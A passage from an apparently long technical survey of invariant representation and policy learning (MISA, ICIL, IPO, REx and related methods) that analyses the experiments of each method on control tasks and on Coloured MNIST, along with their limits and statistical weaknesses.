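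Two of the experiments used images from Cheetah Run, a dm_control task in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run fast. One tested the learned model of the environment. Zhang and colleagues gave two training environments random background colours and measured the model's prediction error on two other colours, with ten random seeds. MISA had a lower error than a model trained on the pooled data from both environments. MISA did worse when trained on only one environment, and Lyle reports that its representation then appeared to include the background. This is expected, because the classifier has nothing to distinguish when there is only one environment. With IRM's gradient penalty, the error started much higher and fell very slowly, and the experimenters found IRM very brittle to tune.

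The other Cheetah experiment varied the camera angle. An expert policy was trained on the cheetah's joint readings, and networks then learned to predict its actions from images filmed at two angles. On a third angle, every method's error rose during training, but MISA's rose significantly more slowly than that of networks trained without the invariance terms, whether on one angle or both. MISA therefore slowed overfitting to the training angles but did not stop it.

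The cart-pole experiment, unlike the other two, measured how well an agent performs with the learned representation. It is harder because the policy and the representation change together. When the true reading was noisy, MISA had a far smaller generalisation gap than either plain SAC or SAC with the IRM penalty on its critic's loss. MISA also improved on plain SAC when the reading was exact.

IRM's weak result may be because the cart-pole agent received an environment identifier, which allows a nonlinear critic to fit both environments closely and so avoid the penalty. Another possible explanation is that the critic's targets depend on its own predictions, so a spurious feature can influence both.

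IRM's penalty also grows with the critic's predictions, which makes its coefficient hard to set. If the critic predicts Q where the target is y, the squared error is (Q − y)², and the squared slope in IRM's penalty is 4Q²(Q − y)² when the error is the same everywhere. The penalty is then 4 times the squared error when Q is 1 but 40,000 times the squared error when Q is 100. A cart-pole agent's discounted returns can grow from near zero to almost 100 during training, so a coefficient that suits the start could be far too large by the end. Zhang and colleagues do not include the coefficient in their list of settings, so it is hard to judge whether better tuning would have changed the result.

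MISA differs from plain SAC by adding a model of the environment, a reward model, the classifier and a small penalty on the size of the representation's entries. Zhang and colleagues did not remove these one at a time in cart-pole, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from making the representation invariant.

### The running example under MISA

The running example shows which representations the classifier would reject. The encoder receives the noisy reading x, the copy z = ks and the identifier k. Both s and the noise are Gaussian. The table lists five possible representations, and the last column gives the lowest average training error that a linear prediction of s can achieve from each one.

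| Representation | Variance at k = 1 | Variance at k = 2 | Best possible classifier accuracy | Training error for s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 0.091 |
| z | 1 | 4 | 66% | 0.10 |
| 0.5x + 0.3z (the ERM solution) | 0.665 | 1.235 | 57% | 0.05 |
| z/k | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| x − ⅔z | 0.211 | 0.211 | 50% | 1 |

The classifier detects the copy because large values are more common in the second environment. It also detects the pooled ERM solution, though less reliably. It cannot detect z divided by the identifier, which equals s exactly and so has the same distribution in both environments. Because this representation predicts s without error, it has a lower MISA loss than x. A nonlinear encoder could therefore satisfy every part of the objective while depending entirely on the copy and the identifier. If the encoder learned true division, it would also work at k = 3 with a label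 of 3. But as with ERM and IRM, the training data determine the right factor only for labels 1 and 2.

The block condition also allows this solution. When the true reading is noisy, x does not determine s, and s can be recovered exactly only from the copy and the identifier together. The theorem about causal ancestors assumes that the ancestors are among the inputs, which is true in the cart-pole experiment only when the reading is exact.

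The encoder in the cart-pole experiment was linear, so it could not divide. Among weighted sums of x and z, only multiples of x and of x − ⅔z have the same distribution in both environments. The feature x − ⅔z equals s/3 plus noise in the first environment and −s/3 plus noise in the second. The classifier cannot detect the reversed sign because s is symmetric around zero, but a single reward or dynamics model could not use the feature in both environments. The encoder cannot output it alongside x either, because the classifier would detect that the two are positively correlated in one environment and negatively correlated in the other. Adding a multiple of the identifier would shift the average, which the classifier would also detect. This leaves x, with an error of 0.091 at k = 3.

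MISA's success in cart-pole may thus be partly due to its simple encoder. In the Cheetah experiments, the encoder was a convolutional network, and the background colour could identify the training environment. Such a network could in principle encode the state differently for each training colour while the classifier still did no better than chance.

The last row of the table shows a general limit of the classifier, which compares how often each value of the representation occurs in each environment but not what the value means there. It can therefore penalise the right feature when the agent visits different states in different environments. Suppose the pole swings half as fast in the second environment, so s has a variance of 1/4 there. The copy z = 2s then has a variance of 1 in both environments and passes, while the variance of x falls from 1.1 to 0.35, which lets the classifier identify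 the environment. Lyle warns that a policy may well visit different states in different environments, particularly early in training.

### Later methods

Imitation learning from fixed examples avoids part of this problem, because the learner's policy cannot change the training data. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* adapts MISA to this setting as ICIL. It keeps the two encoders and the classifier, drops the reward model and adds a penalty on information shared by the two representations, to discourage the environment-specific encoder from duplicating the state. ICIL also steers the policy towards actions whose predicted results resemble observations in the expert's data, since a copied policy can otherwise drift into situations the expert never met.

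Besides cart-pole, the experiments covered two other control tasks with scaled copies and the video game BeamRider. In the control tasks, the copies were scaled by 1 and 2 in training and by random factors between −1 and 1 in the test, so a copy could have the wrong sign. In the running example, the pooled ERM solution has an average error of about 0.31 over that range, compared with 0.091 for x alone. In BeamRider, the training images were tilted 10 degrees to the left or right and the test images were level, so the test condition lay between the two training conditions. ICIL did better on unseen environments than the competing methods. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to four standard imitation methods generally did not improve them and made training less stable, consistent with IRM's weak result in cart-pole.

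ICIL also learned, from hospital records, to imitate clinicians' decisions about when to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. The experimenters added a variable that agreed with the clinicians' decision 10 per cent of the time in one training environment, 20 per cent in the other and 80 per cent in the test environment. ICIL matched 85.5 per cent of decisions in the test environment, compared with 78.3 per cent for behaviour cloning and 79.4 per cent for the best competing method. A policy that relied only on the added variable would have learned to do the opposite of what the variable indicated, and would have matched about 20 per cent. Behaviour cloning was therefore relying mostly on the patients' measurements. These figures measure agreement with clinicians, so they do not show whether patients would have fared better.

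MISA and ICIL both require a label showing which environment each example came from. *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement. Its method alters the noise part of an observation's representation, decodes the result into a new observation, and penalises any change in the causal part. This compares two versions of the same situation, so in the running example it could detect x − ⅔z, whose value changes with k even when s does not. The method depends on the decoder producing realistic alterations.

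In experiments with three simulated robots and BeamRider, they trained on five environments and tested on five others. For the robots, they multiplied three of the state variables by a different random matrix in each environment and added noise to the originals. Their method outperformed one that, like MISA, maximises the uncertainty of an environment classifier, although that method had access to the environment labels. The policies did not receive the labels as inputs, so they could not use the shortcut of dividing by an identifier.

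Other work has tried to give the approach a stronger theoretical basis. In their 2022 workshop paper *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf treat policies, representations and dynamics within one framework. They prove that the causal representation is identifiable and generalises, given diverse training environments and mild assumptions about how environments change. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the fact that each state variable usually depends on only a few others, and builds a separate abstraction for each variable.

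*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) avoids having to discover the causal variables from a few environments by deriving abstractions from the causes of chosen properties of a system. The resulting models are much smaller and still support good policies on several standard benchmarks. However, the method requires an exact analysis of the full model, which an agent learning by trial and error does not have.

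In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) added eight inputs to cart-pole that correlated with the best action in four training environments but were noise in the test. Standard PPO scored 416 in training and 15 in the test. When the researchers removed the spurious inputs by hand, leaving only the four true state variables, the agent scored the maximum of 500 in both. This shows how well an agent could do with perfect variable selection, but it does not test a method for selecting the variables.

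In the same experiment, using the shortcut raised the training score. With a pole three times as heavy, PPO with all twelve inputs scored 490 in training and 14 in the test. PPO with only the true variables scored 346 in training and 347 in the test.

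## Averaging one policy per environment: linear control, coloured keys and doors

MISA looks for invariance in how states and rewards develop, which requires a learned model of the task. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (IPO; Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) instead looks for invariance in the actions, by searching for features on which a single rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training domain.

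In their main example, a robot in a small grid of cells must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. All the rooms with red keys form one domain and all the rooms with green keys form another, and each layout within a domain is an environment. IPO takes the two-level objective of IRM and replaces the loss with the expected return. If Φ turns an observation into features, π turns the features into actions, and Rᵈ is the average return in domain d, IPO solves

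maximise over Φ and π: Σ_d Rᵈ(π∘Φ)

subject to: in every training domain d, no other action rule π̄ gives a higher Rᵈ(π̄∘Φ).

Sonar and colleagues describe the resulting features as the "causes of successful actions". They expect learning these to be much simpler than learning a complete causal model, because the agent needs to know only what makes an action succeed. The training domains must differ in ways that leave the best actions unchanged, such as the colour of a key. The researchers ultimately want a high return in the worst domain the robot might meet, including domains outside training.

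### A game with one policy per domain

The constraint is as hard to enforce here as it was in IRM. Sonar and colleagues avoid the gradient penalty and borrow a different approach from Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. This gives each of the m training environments its own classifier. All predictions come from the average,

w_av = (w¹ + w² + … + wᵐ)/m,

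and training adjusts each classifier to reduce the loss of the average in that classifier's own environment. A Nash equilibrium is a set of classifiers in which no change to a single one would reduce the loss in its environment.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at equilibrium are exactly IRM's invariant predictors. If there are two environments and some classifier w′ does better than the average in the first, changing w¹ to 2w′ − w² makes the average equal to w′, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to the second environment, so the average at an equilibrium must be the best classifier for both. Conversely, if an average is best in every environment, no change can improve on it, so it is an equilibrium average. The proof requires that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, which is true of linear functions and approximately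 true of neural networks. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) points out that the game also removes IRMv1's restriction to a linear w.

IPO uses policies in place of classifiers. With red and green keys, training goes as follows:

1. The average policy acts in rooms with red keys, and PPO uses the results to update the red policy while the green policy stays fixed.
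2. The new average acts in rooms with green keys, and PPO updates only the green policy.
3. The two steps repeat until training ends. In new domains, the agent acts on the average.

When the robot chooses from a list of actions, each policy gives every action a score. IPO averages the scores before converting them to probabilities. For continuous actions such as torques, each policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and IPO averages both.

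Taking turns does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. When Ahuja and colleagues trained classifiers on coloured images of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88 and 75 per cent as one classifier kept increasing the average's reliance on colour and the other kept reducing it. They stopped training in the low-accuracy phase, using a threshold chosen from the accuracy curve. This rule works only if the experimenter already knows that the better predictor has the lower training accuracy. On Coloured MNIST, the game with fixed features averaged 59.9 per cent accuracy in the test environment over ten runs (standard deviation 2.7), and IRM averaged 62.8 per cent (standard deviation 9.6).

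### Why the features can stay fixed

In most of their experiments, Sonar and colleagues set Φ to the identity instead of training it, so each policy received the raw observation. They reasoned that if some Φ extracts the useful features and π acts on them, a single network can do both jobs. For example, a policy that receives the key's colour as input can still give it a weight of zero.

Such a policy always exists, but it does not always satisfy the constraint. When the policies can see every input, ignoring an input is optimal only if using it would not improve the return in any training domain. A theorem by Ahuja and colleagues supports fixing Φ, but it assumes that Φ is invertible, which means Φ cannot discard any information.

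In the running example, the best linear predictor is z in the first environment and 0.5z in the second, so no average is best in both and the game has no equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists for linear models if the weights have limits, but it is sure to be invariant only if the weights lie strictly inside those limits. If every weight must lie between −10 and 10, the game ends with weights on x and z of 10 and 10 in the first predictor, and −10 and −9 in the second. Their average is 0.5z, which relies entirely on the scaled copy. Its error at k = 3 is 0.25, compared with 0.185 for ERM and 0.091 for the best predictor that uses only x. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) examines the convergence of such games in more detail.

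Without noise in x, the only linear predictor that is perfect in both environments uses x alone, so the game has the right equilibrium even when the features Φ are fixed. Fixing Φ is therefore safe only when the useful inputs are enough to determine the best action. This condition held in the linear control task that Sonar and colleagues used as their first test.

### Linear control with distractors

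Song and colleagues devised this task to study agents that overfit to their observations. The state s is a list of 20 numbers, and the action a is another 20. Each step follows

s′ = As + Ba,

where A and B are fixed matrices. The agent pays a cost at each step equal to the sum of the squares of the numbers in s and a, so it should bring the state to zero without using large actions. Control engineers call this problem the linear quadratic regulator. It is a common stand-in for deep reinforcement learning because its optimal policy is known exactly.

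The agent does not observe s directly. Its observation has two blocks,

o = (W_c s, W_d s),

where W_c and W_d are random matrices that preserve lengths. The useful block, W_c s, has 20 numbers and means the same thing everywhere. The distractor block, W_d s, has 1,000 numbers and uses a different matrix in each environment. (Each domain has only one member here.) Both blocks contain the whole state. The policy is a matrix K, with a = Ko.

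With one training environment, the agent can compute the best action from either block or from any mixture of the two, and all of these policies have the same training cost. In a new environment, only the policy that ignores the distractor still works. Each training environment places 20 conditions on the 1,020 weights that determine each action, so with random distractors it takes 51 environments to leave a single solution. With ten environments, some policies that use only the distractor are still optimal in all ten.

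Song and colleagues worked out which solution gradient descent finds in a one-step version of the task, where the agent should choose a₀ = −s₀. Starting from zero weights, with m training environments whose distractors do not overlap, gradient descent gives the useful block a share of

m/(m + 1)

of the correct action and gets the remaining 1/(m + 1) from the distractor. With one environment, the shares are equal. With ten, the useful block supplies 91 per cent. Gradient descent uses both blocks because increasing the weights on either one reduces the cost.

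If the weights start at random values instead, gradient descent cannot change all of them, because the observations from two environments span only 40 of the 1,020 dimensions. The weights in the other 980 keep their initial values, which have no effect in training but affect the output when a new distractor appears. In a related result, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* that whether a controller copes with starting states it did not train on depends on how widely the system explores from the training states.

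Sonar and colleagues compared IPO with two baselines that trained on the pooled costs of all the environments. One used a single matrix K. The other was overparameterised, writing K as a product of two matrices that together have about ten times as many weights as K. Song and colleagues had found that this steers training towards simpler policies, although it does not enlarge the set of possible policies. The table gives the average cost in a new environment over ten random seeds, with standard deviations. Lower is better, and the oracle is the best policy with direct access to the state.

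| Method | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 |
| Overparameterised | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 |
| IPO, fixed features | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
| IPO, trained features | 71.3 ± 2.1 | 53.9 ± 1.1 | 45.3 ± 0.45 |
| Oracle | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO's lead over both baselines is large compared with the spread between seeds. With fixed features, IPO removes 29 per cent of gradient descent's excess cost over the oracle with two environments and 70 per cent with ten. Sonar and colleagues conclude that training the features makes little difference. That is roughly true with three or more environments, but with two, training them lowered the cost by 7.5, about as much as the gap between fixed-feature IPO and the overparameterised policy. The overparameterised policy beat IPO with five environments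 and a distractor of only 100 numbers, where its cost was 36.3, compared with 42.5 for IPO with fixed features and 38.5 with trained ones.

### Where the improvement comes from

The invariance constraint cannot explain these results by itself, because policies that read only the distractor also satisfy it. Plain gradient descent would not explain them either. For linear policies, each policy's gradient is 1/m times the gradient of the cost in its own environment, so when all the policies take a small step, their average moves in the same direction as in pooled training, only more slowly.

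However, Sonar and colleagues used Adam for every method, and Adam initially changes all weights by about the same amount, regardless of the size of their gradients. This favours the distractor, which carries as strong a signal as the useful block but spreads it over 50 times as many inputs. Equal changes to all the weights therefore have about √50, or 7, times as much effect through the distractor as through the useful block.

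Training on several environments weakens this effect, and the game weakens it more. In pooled training, one set of weight changes has to fit m unrelated distractors, which reduces its effect in each environment by a factor of about √m. In the game, each policy fits only one distractor, and averaging then divides the effect by m. The policies' changes to the useful block agree with one another, so averaging does not reduce them. The useful block's share of the action is then roughly

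1/(1 + 7/√m) in pooled training and 1/(1 + 7/m) in the game.

These shares can be converted to costs by assuming that A shrinks the state by 1 per cent per step, as it does in Song and colleagues' settings. This assumption reproduces the oracle's cost of 32.1.

| Training | Useful block's share | Estimated cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 2 environments | 17% | 96 | 97.7 |
| Game, 2 environments | 22% | 76 | 78.8 |
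| Pooled, 10 environments | 31% | 58 | 68.8 |
| Game, 10 environments | 59% | 38 | 43.2 |

The estimates are too low, probably because they leave out the leftover initial weights and the policy's accidental responses to a new distractor. They also come within 8 points of the measured costs for distractors of 100 and 2,000 numbers. This rough calculation suggests, but doesn't prove, that IPO's advantage came from the way Adam interacts with separate policies. If so, the advantage should mostly disappear when the experiment is repeated with plain gradient descent.

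### A later test of the same task

In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) reran IPO with its developers' code. They trained on two environments with 100 random seeds and made the task harder by shrinking the useful block to a tenth of its original scale. They also initialised all the weights close to zero. The table shows how far the cost exceeded the oracle's in new environments.

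| Method | 500 distractor inputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 32.6 ± 5.0 | 27.3 ± 2.8 | 24.8 ± 0.4 |
| Overparameterised | 25.8 ± 1.5 | 24.9 ± 1.1 | 24.9 ± 0.4 |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 28.2 ± 0.0 | 28.2 ± 0.0 | 28.2 ± 0.0 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

All the methods were optimal in training. In new environments, IPO was worse than the overparameterised policy for the two smaller distractors and no better for the largest. In this version the state shrinks by 20 per cent per step without any control, so an agent that never acts has a cost about 28.2 higher than the optimal policy's, assuming that each number in the starting state has a variance of 1. IPO's results were therefore close to that agent's, and with 500 distractor inputs they were worse.

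Agarwal and colleagues blame a limitation of IRM, which accepts any solution with zero training error. The change of scale also matters. When the useful inputs are ten times smaller, the useful block accounts for only 2 or 3 per cent of the action in the calculation above, under either pooled training or the game. This would hide most of the advantage IPO had in the original task. The two experiments are compatible, and together they show that IPO's benefit depends on how easily training can pick up the useful inputs.

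Agarwal and colleagues' own method succeeds because it uses more information. It treats two situations as similar if the optimal actions are the same in both, now and in the steps that follow. In the linear task, it finds pairs of similar observations, one from each environment, and trains the policy's first layer to respond identically to both. Since the paired observations differ only in the distractor, this removes the policy's response to that difference. The method needs optimal policies for the training environments, or good approximations, to find these pairs.

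*Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) instead uses statistical tests, as ICP does, to choose which of a patient's features a policy may use. On the original medical data, this method and policies without an invariance test earned similar rewards in every test environment. A likely reason is that the test environments differed too little from the training ones for an invariant policy to have an advantage.

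### Coloured keys

The key experiment used a 5 × 5 grid. The robot trained on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and received a reward only when it reached the goal. The reward was 1 − 0.9t/250, where t is the number of steps it took. The test used 50 layouts from each domain and from a new domain with grey keys. These are the average rewards over ten seeds, with standard deviations:

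| Method | Red (training) | Green (training) | Grey (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 ± 0.004 | 0.94 ± 0.005 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| IPO | 0.94 ± 0.003 | 0.94 ± 0.003 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The averages for grey keys differ by 0.05, which is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so with ten seeds the gap could easily be chance. The evidence that IPO is more consistent is stronger, because its standard deviation is a quarter of PPO's. Some PPO runs must have performed badly with grey keys while others performed well, although all of them did about equally well in training.

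The grey key is also an unusual kind of new colour. The software represents colours as whole numbers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, and Sonar and colleagues chose grey because its number is furthest from those of the training colours. If a green key shifts an action's score by 0.1 compared with a red one, a grey key would shift it by 0.5 under a linear response. A small sensitivity to colour that is harmless in training can therefore change the robot's choice in the test. This resembles the cart-pole test, in which the factor on the scaled copy rose from 2 to 3. The test is less informative about a robot with a camera, for which grey would not be five times as far from red as green is.

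Two other differences between the methods make the comparison harder to interpret. IPO's learning rate was half of PPO's, and its agent combined two networks instead of one. Combining policies may itself improve generalisation, which is the subject of *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Kirk and colleagues note that LEEP, the algorithm based on an agent's uncertainty about its environment, also trains separate policies on subsets of the training levels and combines them. Sonar and colleagues did not include a fairer baseline, which would average two PPO networks, each trained on both red and green keys at IPO's learning rate.

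### Opening doors

In the last experiment, a simulated robot had to use a hook to open a door. The two training domains had hinge friction of 0 and 0.1, and the door's position, height, width and other properties varied within each. There were 32 training environments, three-quarters of them in one domain. Sonar and colleagues tested the robot on 100 doors at each of several much higher levels of friction. The table gives the percentage of doors it opened, averaged over five seeds.

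| Hinge friction | PPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 96.6 ± 2.1 | 99.0 ± 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 94.0 ± 3.6 | 96.0 ± 2.7 |
| 1.3 | 89.8 ± 8.1 | 93.8 ± 5.9 |
| 1.4 | 83.4 ± 12.0 | 87.4 ± 9.8 |
| 1.5 | 78.2 ± 13.7 | 81.0 ± 12.6 |

IPO has the higher average at every level of friction, but the five comparisons are not independent because they test the same policies. At a friction of 1.1, the difference is about twice its standard error. At 1.5, it is only a third of its standard error, which is weak evidence that IPO performs better on the stiffest doors.

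The two methods differed more clearly in how their robots opened the doors. PPO learned to push with the outside of the hook in three of its five runs, to hook the handle in one, and to mix the two in another. IPO hooked the handle in all five. If the method made no difference, there would be a 1 in 42 chance that all four runs without consistent hooking came from PPO. According to Sonar and colleagues, hooking is more robust at high friction, but it does not guarantee success, since IPO's runs still varied widely at a friction of 1.5. As with the keys, IPO used half of PPO's learning rate and averaged two networks, and either difference could have affected which technique it learned.

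It is also unclear whether the invariance principle applies to this task. The colour of a key and the distractor in linear control change only what the agent observes, so the same action rule can be optimal in every domain. Friction changes how the door moves, and a stiffer hinge may require more force. The robot observes the position and velocity of the hook and the position of the handle, but not the friction. If the best torque differs between the two training domains, no single action rule is optimal in both, and IPO's constraint has no exact solution. In that case, the door results measure how well an averaged policy tolerates a change in the dynamics, not whether IPO removes a spurious feature.

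## Penalising unequal losses: risk extrapolation in simulated robots

IRM and IPO require one predictor or policy to be optimal in every training environment, which is hard to check during training. Risk extrapolation (REx), which David Krueger and his colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, takes a simpler approach and pushes the average loss, or risk, in each training environment towards equality. If a predictor does better in one environment than in another, it may be using a feature that is more reliable in the first.

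### The variance penalty

The main version of the method, V-REx, adds the variance of the losses to the training objective:

minimise over θ: Σₑ Rᵉ(θ) + β · Var(R¹(θ), …, Rᵐ(θ)).

Here θ stands for the predictor's parameters, Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and m is the number of training environments. With β = 0, the objective is ERM with equal weight on each environment. As β grows without limit, the losses have to become exactly equal.

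The penalty can deliberately make a predictor worse in its easiest environment. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) derives the gradient of V-REx, which shows how. For the objective above, training follows the gradient of each environment's loss with the weight

1 + (2β/m)(Rᵉ − R̄),

where R̄ is the mean of the losses. If Rᵉ is far enough below the mean, the weight is negative and training raises the loss in that environment. In the running example, the ERM solution 0.5x + 0.3z has losses of 0.065 and 0.035. With β = 100, the weights at that point are 2.5 and −0.5, so the next step favours a lower loss in the first environment and a higher one in the second. The sacrifice makes sense if the low loss in the second environment comes from a spurious feature that happens to work best there.

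A minimax version, MM-REx, shows why the method is called "extrapolation". Robust optimisation, an older method, minimises the largest loss in any training environment, which is the same as the largest weighted average of the losses when the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. MM-REx also allows negative weights, down to −β. With two environments and β = 1, the harder one gets a weight of 2 and the easier one −1, which imitates an environment that exaggerates the difference between them. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable, and used it for most of their experiments.

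The extrapolation is exact if the new environment's data distribution equals such a weighted sum of the training distributions. Coloured MNIST meets this condition because its test environment equals 8 times the first training environment minus 7 times the second (8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10 per cent agreement between colour and label). Any predictor with equal losses in the two training environments therefore has the same loss in the test environment. The condition fails for a scaled copy, because no weighted sum of data with factors 1 and 2 produces data with factor 3.

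### Three interventions on each variable

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses across environments can identify causes in a linear system, where every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. For each input variable, the training environments must include three that fix it at three different values. The only linear predictor with the same mean squared error in all the environments is then the one with the true causal weights. The theorem assumes that the inputs include all the target's causes, that no environment intervenes on the target, and that the noise in the target is the same in every environment.

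The number three comes from a quadratic equation. Suppose some of the predictor's weights are wrong. Among the variables with wrong weights, choose one, X, that does not affect any of the others, and let α be the error in its weight. If an experimenter fixes X at the value v, the prediction error is αv plus terms that do not depend on v. Its mean square is

α²v² + 2αcv + d,

where c and d are constants. A quadratic can take the same value at two different points but not at three. Two interventions could therefore leave the losses equal by coincidence, but a third rules this out unless α is zero.

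With ten input variables, the theorem requires 30 interventions. ICP's guarantee requires only one per variable, because ICP compares the whole distribution of errors and not just their average size. Krueger and colleagues' second theorem covers nonlinear predictors, but it requires equal losses under every possible intervention on the inputs. That would take infinitely many environments, which no experimenter could supply, so they offer the theorem as an explanation of the principle.

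### The running example under equal losses

For the predictor ax + bz, the losses at k = 1 and k = 2 are equal when

(1 − a − b)² = (1 − a − 2b)².

This holds if b = 0, which is the desired solution. It also holds if one bracket is the negative of the other, which means a + 1.5b = 1. The best predictor of this kind is about 0.53x + 0.32z. It estimates 0.84s in the first environment and 1.16s in the second, so its errors are equally large but in opposite directions.

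| Predictor | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = 2 | Error at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.5x + 0.3z | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.185 |
| Equal losses: 0.53x + 0.32z | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
| x alone: 0.909x | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Among predictors with equal losses, REx selects the one with the lowest training error, which is 0.53x + 0.32z. At k = 3, this predictor does worse than the ERM solution. IRM rejects both because rescaling their outputs would reduce the error in each environment.

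A third training environment with a different factor forces the weight on z to zero. The theorem does not cover this case, because x and z are both effects of s. But the loss is again quadratic, this time in k, so it cannot take the same value at three different factors unless b = 0.

This conclusion depends on exact equality, however, and a finite penalty may not achieve it. If the third factor is 1.5, the predictor 0.53x + 0.32z has an error of 0.028 there, not far from 0.053. Its V-REx objective would still be lower than that of 0.909x unless β were above about 1,000. A third factor of 4 would make the problem much clearer, because the error there is 0.65.

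### Walking and spinning with scaled copies

The control experiments used the same kind of observation as the cart-pole experiment, with scaled copies of one or two state variables. The scaling factors were also the same: 1 and 2 in training and 3 in the test. The published formula for the observation does not include an environment identifier.

The agent was SAC with an added reward predictor, which learned to predict the next three rewards from the observation and the next three actions. Krueger and colleagues compared plain training (ERM) with versions that added the V-REx or IRM penalty. They appear to have applied the penalties to the reward predictor's loss, though they don't say so explicitly.

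They chose the settings for both methods on a third task, cartpole_swingup. They tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, tried increasing the penalty after 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 iterations, and settled on a weight of 1 and 10,000 iterations. They then used these settings for walker_walk, in which a simulated two-legged robot must walk, and finger_spin, in which a robotic finger must spin an object. Over ten runs on each task, REx outperformed both IRM and ERM.

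Tuning on a separate task is more careful than tuning on test accuracy, the method used in the original Coloured MNIST experiments. But the tuning task had the same kind of spurious feature as the other two tasks. Someone who doesn't know what will change between training and deployment could not build such a task.

### Why REx did better than IRM

The running example favours IRM, so REx's success in these tasks needs an explanation. Krueger and colleagues point to covariate shift, where some inputs are more common in one environment than in another but their relation to the target stays the same. It arises naturally in reinforcement learning because chance and the agent's policy determine which states the agent visits. A network with limited capacity tends to fit the most common inputs best, and so does badly in environments where other inputs are common. REx counteracts this by giving more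 weight to environments with high losses.

They tested this idea on versions of Coloured MNIST in which the mix of digits or shades also differed between the training environments. V-REx outperformed IRM on every version. They also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. In some of the most imbalanced cases, V-REx did better than chance with 2 to 24 per cent of the settings, and IRM with none.

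Unequal noise has the opposite effect. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, X₁ causes the target Y, and Y causes X₂. ICP rejected X₁ because Y was noisier in one environment, and REx rejects it for the same reason. If only the noise in Y differs, equal losses require a predictor that uses only X₂. In one such simulated problem, the mean squared error in the weights on non-causal variables was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting an estimate of each environment's noise from its loss did not solve the problem.

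Control tasks can have both covariate shift and unequal noise. Krueger and colleagues conclude from REx's better results that its robustness to covariate shift mattered more. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the two separately. One could test the explanation by training the reward predictors on fixed data in which both environments contain the same states.

The amount of noise in the state readings also matters. With a variance of 0.01, as in the cart-pole experiment, the equal-loss solution in the running example becomes about 0.92x + 0.06z. Its error at k = 3 is 0.015, compared with 0.010 for x alone. The flaw that makes REx worse than IRM in the running example would then add very little error.

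REx was also probably far from enforcing equal losses. If its penalty acted on the mean squared error of rewards between 0 and 1, then with two environments and β = 1, the gradient weights could only range from 0.5 to 1.5. IRM's penalty can be much stronger at the same coefficient. For the ERM solution in the running example, with a weight of 1, IRM's penalty is about 0.146 and V-REx's is about 0.0002. A weaker penalty may have interfered less with SAC's training, which would help explain why REx beat IRM but not why it also beat ERM.

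### When to switch on the penalty

Both REx and IRM are sensitive to when the penalty takes effect. In the Coloured MNIST experiments, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by sharply increasing its relative weight after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong from the start, before the network has learned any useful features, the easiest way to satisfy it is to give the same output for every image. If it comes too late, the network has begun to memorise the training examples. The losses in every environment then approach zero, as do the differences between them, so the penalty has little effect.

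They suggest increasing the penalty when accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments starts to fall behind training accuracy. This rule needs no data from the test environment, but they developed it from the same Coloured MNIST runs they use as evidence for it, and they say it needs testing on another task. The rule is also harder to apply to an agent, because its training data keep changing as its policy improves.

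Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, found the same sensitivity in nine methods, including V-REx and IRMv1. On Coloured MNIST, all nine failed when training started from random weights, at all five penalty strengths tested. Training with ERM beforehand helped, but too much of it could reduce test accuracy by more than 20 per cent. These results are optimistic, because the researchers used test accuracy to choose the penalty strength and the stopping point.

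They also started six methods from a network that had learned only from the digits' shapes, and applied the largest penalty in their range. During training, the networks still shifted back towards relying on colour. A penalty strong enough to prevent a network from learning useful features can therefore still be too weak to keep it at the right solution.

Their remedy is to give the network a varied set of features before applying the penalty. They train several networks in turn, and each must do well both on the examples that earlier networks got right and on those they got wrong. They then train a final network to reproduce the outputs of all of them, and use its features as the starting point for V-REx or another method. V-REx reached 53.1 per cent test accuracy when it started from random weights, 69.3 per cent after ordinary ERM training and 70.3 per cent from the varied features. A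 network trained on shape alone reached 72.1 per cent.

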